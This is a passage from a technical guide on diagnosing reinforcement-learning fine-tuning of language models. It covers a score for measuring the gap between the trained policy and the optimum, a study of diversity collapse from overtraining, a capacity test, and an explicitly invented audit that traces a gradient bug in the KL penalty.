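If the optimum is good but the trained policy is not, the next step is to measure how far apart they are. The formula for the optimal policy implies that the following score is the same for every response to a prompt:

g(y) = r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (β+η) log π(y)

The trained policy produces responses with above-average scores too rarely and those with below-average scores too often. The difference between two responses' scores, divided by β+η, is the error in the log ratio of their probabilities. The developer should compute the score g on samples from both the policy and the reference, because a policy that always gives the same answer has a constant score on its own samples, and the missing answers appear only in the reference's samples.

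If the scores are still getting closer together when training ends, the run stopped too soon. If they are spreading apart, training is moving the policy away from its optimum. The cause could be noise in the updates, which larger batches would reduce, or a faulty gradient, which the zero-reward test described earlier can sometimes detect.

A run can also reach a good policy and then train past it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data) without a KL penalty. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

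They attribute the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves. If p is the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, a small increase in p raises coverage at k attempts by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. At k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 12.5%. Further training on a problem with p = 12.5% can't noticeably raise coverage, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most often.

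Chen and colleagues conclude that a single success in eight attempts makes coverage at 256 attempts almost certain, which is usually but not always true. A problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its coverage at 256 attempts is only 40%.

The table shows results for several remedies on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. All the trained models use a version of reinforcement learning that gives less weight to rewards for correct answers.

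| Training | Accuracy, 1 attempt | Coverage, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| Stopped after 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| Skipping problems solved in 6 or more of 8 attempts | 37.9% | 77.2% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% |

Bayesian Boundary Gating, Chen and colleagues' own method, weights each problem by the expected gain in coverage from further training on it. In these experiments, it gave no weight to problems the model solved in four or more of eight attempts and the most weight to those the model never solved.

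Stopping after five epochs recovered most of the lost coverage, so a developer who saved only the final policy would have missed a useful point. But neither early stop is on the frontier, because skipping mastered problems dominates the ten-epoch policy and Bayesian Boundary Gating dominates the five-epoch one. The new method's largest gain in coverage, ten points on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30.

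The study covers one 7B model and one training set. With no penalty and no bonus, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so the results don't show whether a larger β would have prevented the loss. In that case g equals the reward and is the same for all of those policies, which makes saved checkpoints especially useful.

Pynadath and colleagues found that the frontiers of small diffusion models were nearly the same after 50,000 steps of pretraining as after 1,000,000, so later training is not always harmful. A short pilot run may therefore be enough to compare pretraining methods, but it can miss the loss of variety that occurs late in reinforcement learning.

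### Testing the network's limits

The remaining possibility is that the network can't represent the optimum. To test this, the developer fine-tunes the network on samples from the optimal policy, without reinforcement learning. When the reward is right-or-wrong, β is small and there is no entropy bonus, these samples are the base model's correct answers.

The average loss on fresh samples can't fall below the entropy of the optimal policy. The excess over that entropy is the forward KL from the optimum to the trained network. If the excess is close to zero, the network can represent the optimum, and the reinforcement learning caused the gap. If it stays high, the developer should repeat the test with more samples, longer training and a larger network. The excess points to the network's limits only if it persists with more samples and longer training but shrinks with a larger network.

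Success on a few prompts is weak evidence, because a network may fit each prompt separately but not all of them together. The test should cover about as many prompts as the original training did.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a developer trains a model on prompts that each have four correct answers, all one token long. The base model is also the reference policy. On every prompt, it gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and each of 40 wrong answers 0.01.

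The developer tries two settings with three seeds each and measures the policies on held-out prompts. As a low-compute comparison, the developer also runs best-of-6 sampling on the base model, using a program that checks the answers to pick the best sample. The table shows the middle seed for each setting.

| Policy | Accuracy | Reverse KL | Entropy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 0 | 2.87 | none |
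| β = 0.1, η = 0, step 200 | 97% | 0.43 | 1.20 | β = η = 0.05, step 200 |
| β = 0.1, η = 0, final | 99% | 0.77 | 0.58 | β = η = 0.05, final; best-of-6 |
| β = η = 0.05, step 200 | 98% | 0.42 | 1.37 | none |
| β = η = 0.05, final | 99% | 0.67 | 0.74 | best-of-6 |
| Best-of-6 | 99.6% | 0.49 | 1.24 | none |

Variation between seeds can't explain the gap. Final entropy ranges from 0.45 to 0.72 across seeds in the first setting and from 0.60 to 0.85 in the second, so all six runs end far below best-of-6. But the two ranges overlap, so we can't conclude that the second setting is better than the first.

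The diversity measure does not explain the gap either, because one-token answers cannot vary in wording. The optimum does not explain it, since for β = η = 0.05 the formula gives an accuracy of 99.99%, a KL of 0.56 and an entropy of 1.34, which is on the frontier. The final policy is further from the base model than this optimum and less varied. Fine-tuning the network on the base model's correct answers brings it within 0.02 nats of their distribution, so the network can represent a varied and accurate policy.

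The remaining explanation is the training. In the second setting, the objective (reward minus the penalty plus the bonus) has a maximum of 1.039, but its value falls from 1.027 at step 200 to 0.994 at the end. In the final policy, g is 0.962 for the most common correct answer and 1.241 for the rarest, though both would equal 1.039 at the optimum. The policy gives the most common answer 40 times as often as the rarest, which is about 16 times the ratio at the optimum.

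The overlap between the two settings suggests that the coefficients have little effect. To check, the developer starts from the final policy, sets the reward to zero and trains with the KL penalty alone. The KL stays near 0.67 instead of falling. This happens because the code adds the log ratio and the log-probability of each sampled response to the loss and differentiates them. The gradients of both the penalty and the bonus then average to zero, so apart from noise, the runs had optimised only the reward.

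The developer can use the checkpoint from step 200 for now, move both terms into the reward, and train again. If the diagnosis is right, the new run should approach a KL of 0.56 and an entropy of 1.34. If its entropy still falls late in training, the developer can try a larger batch next.
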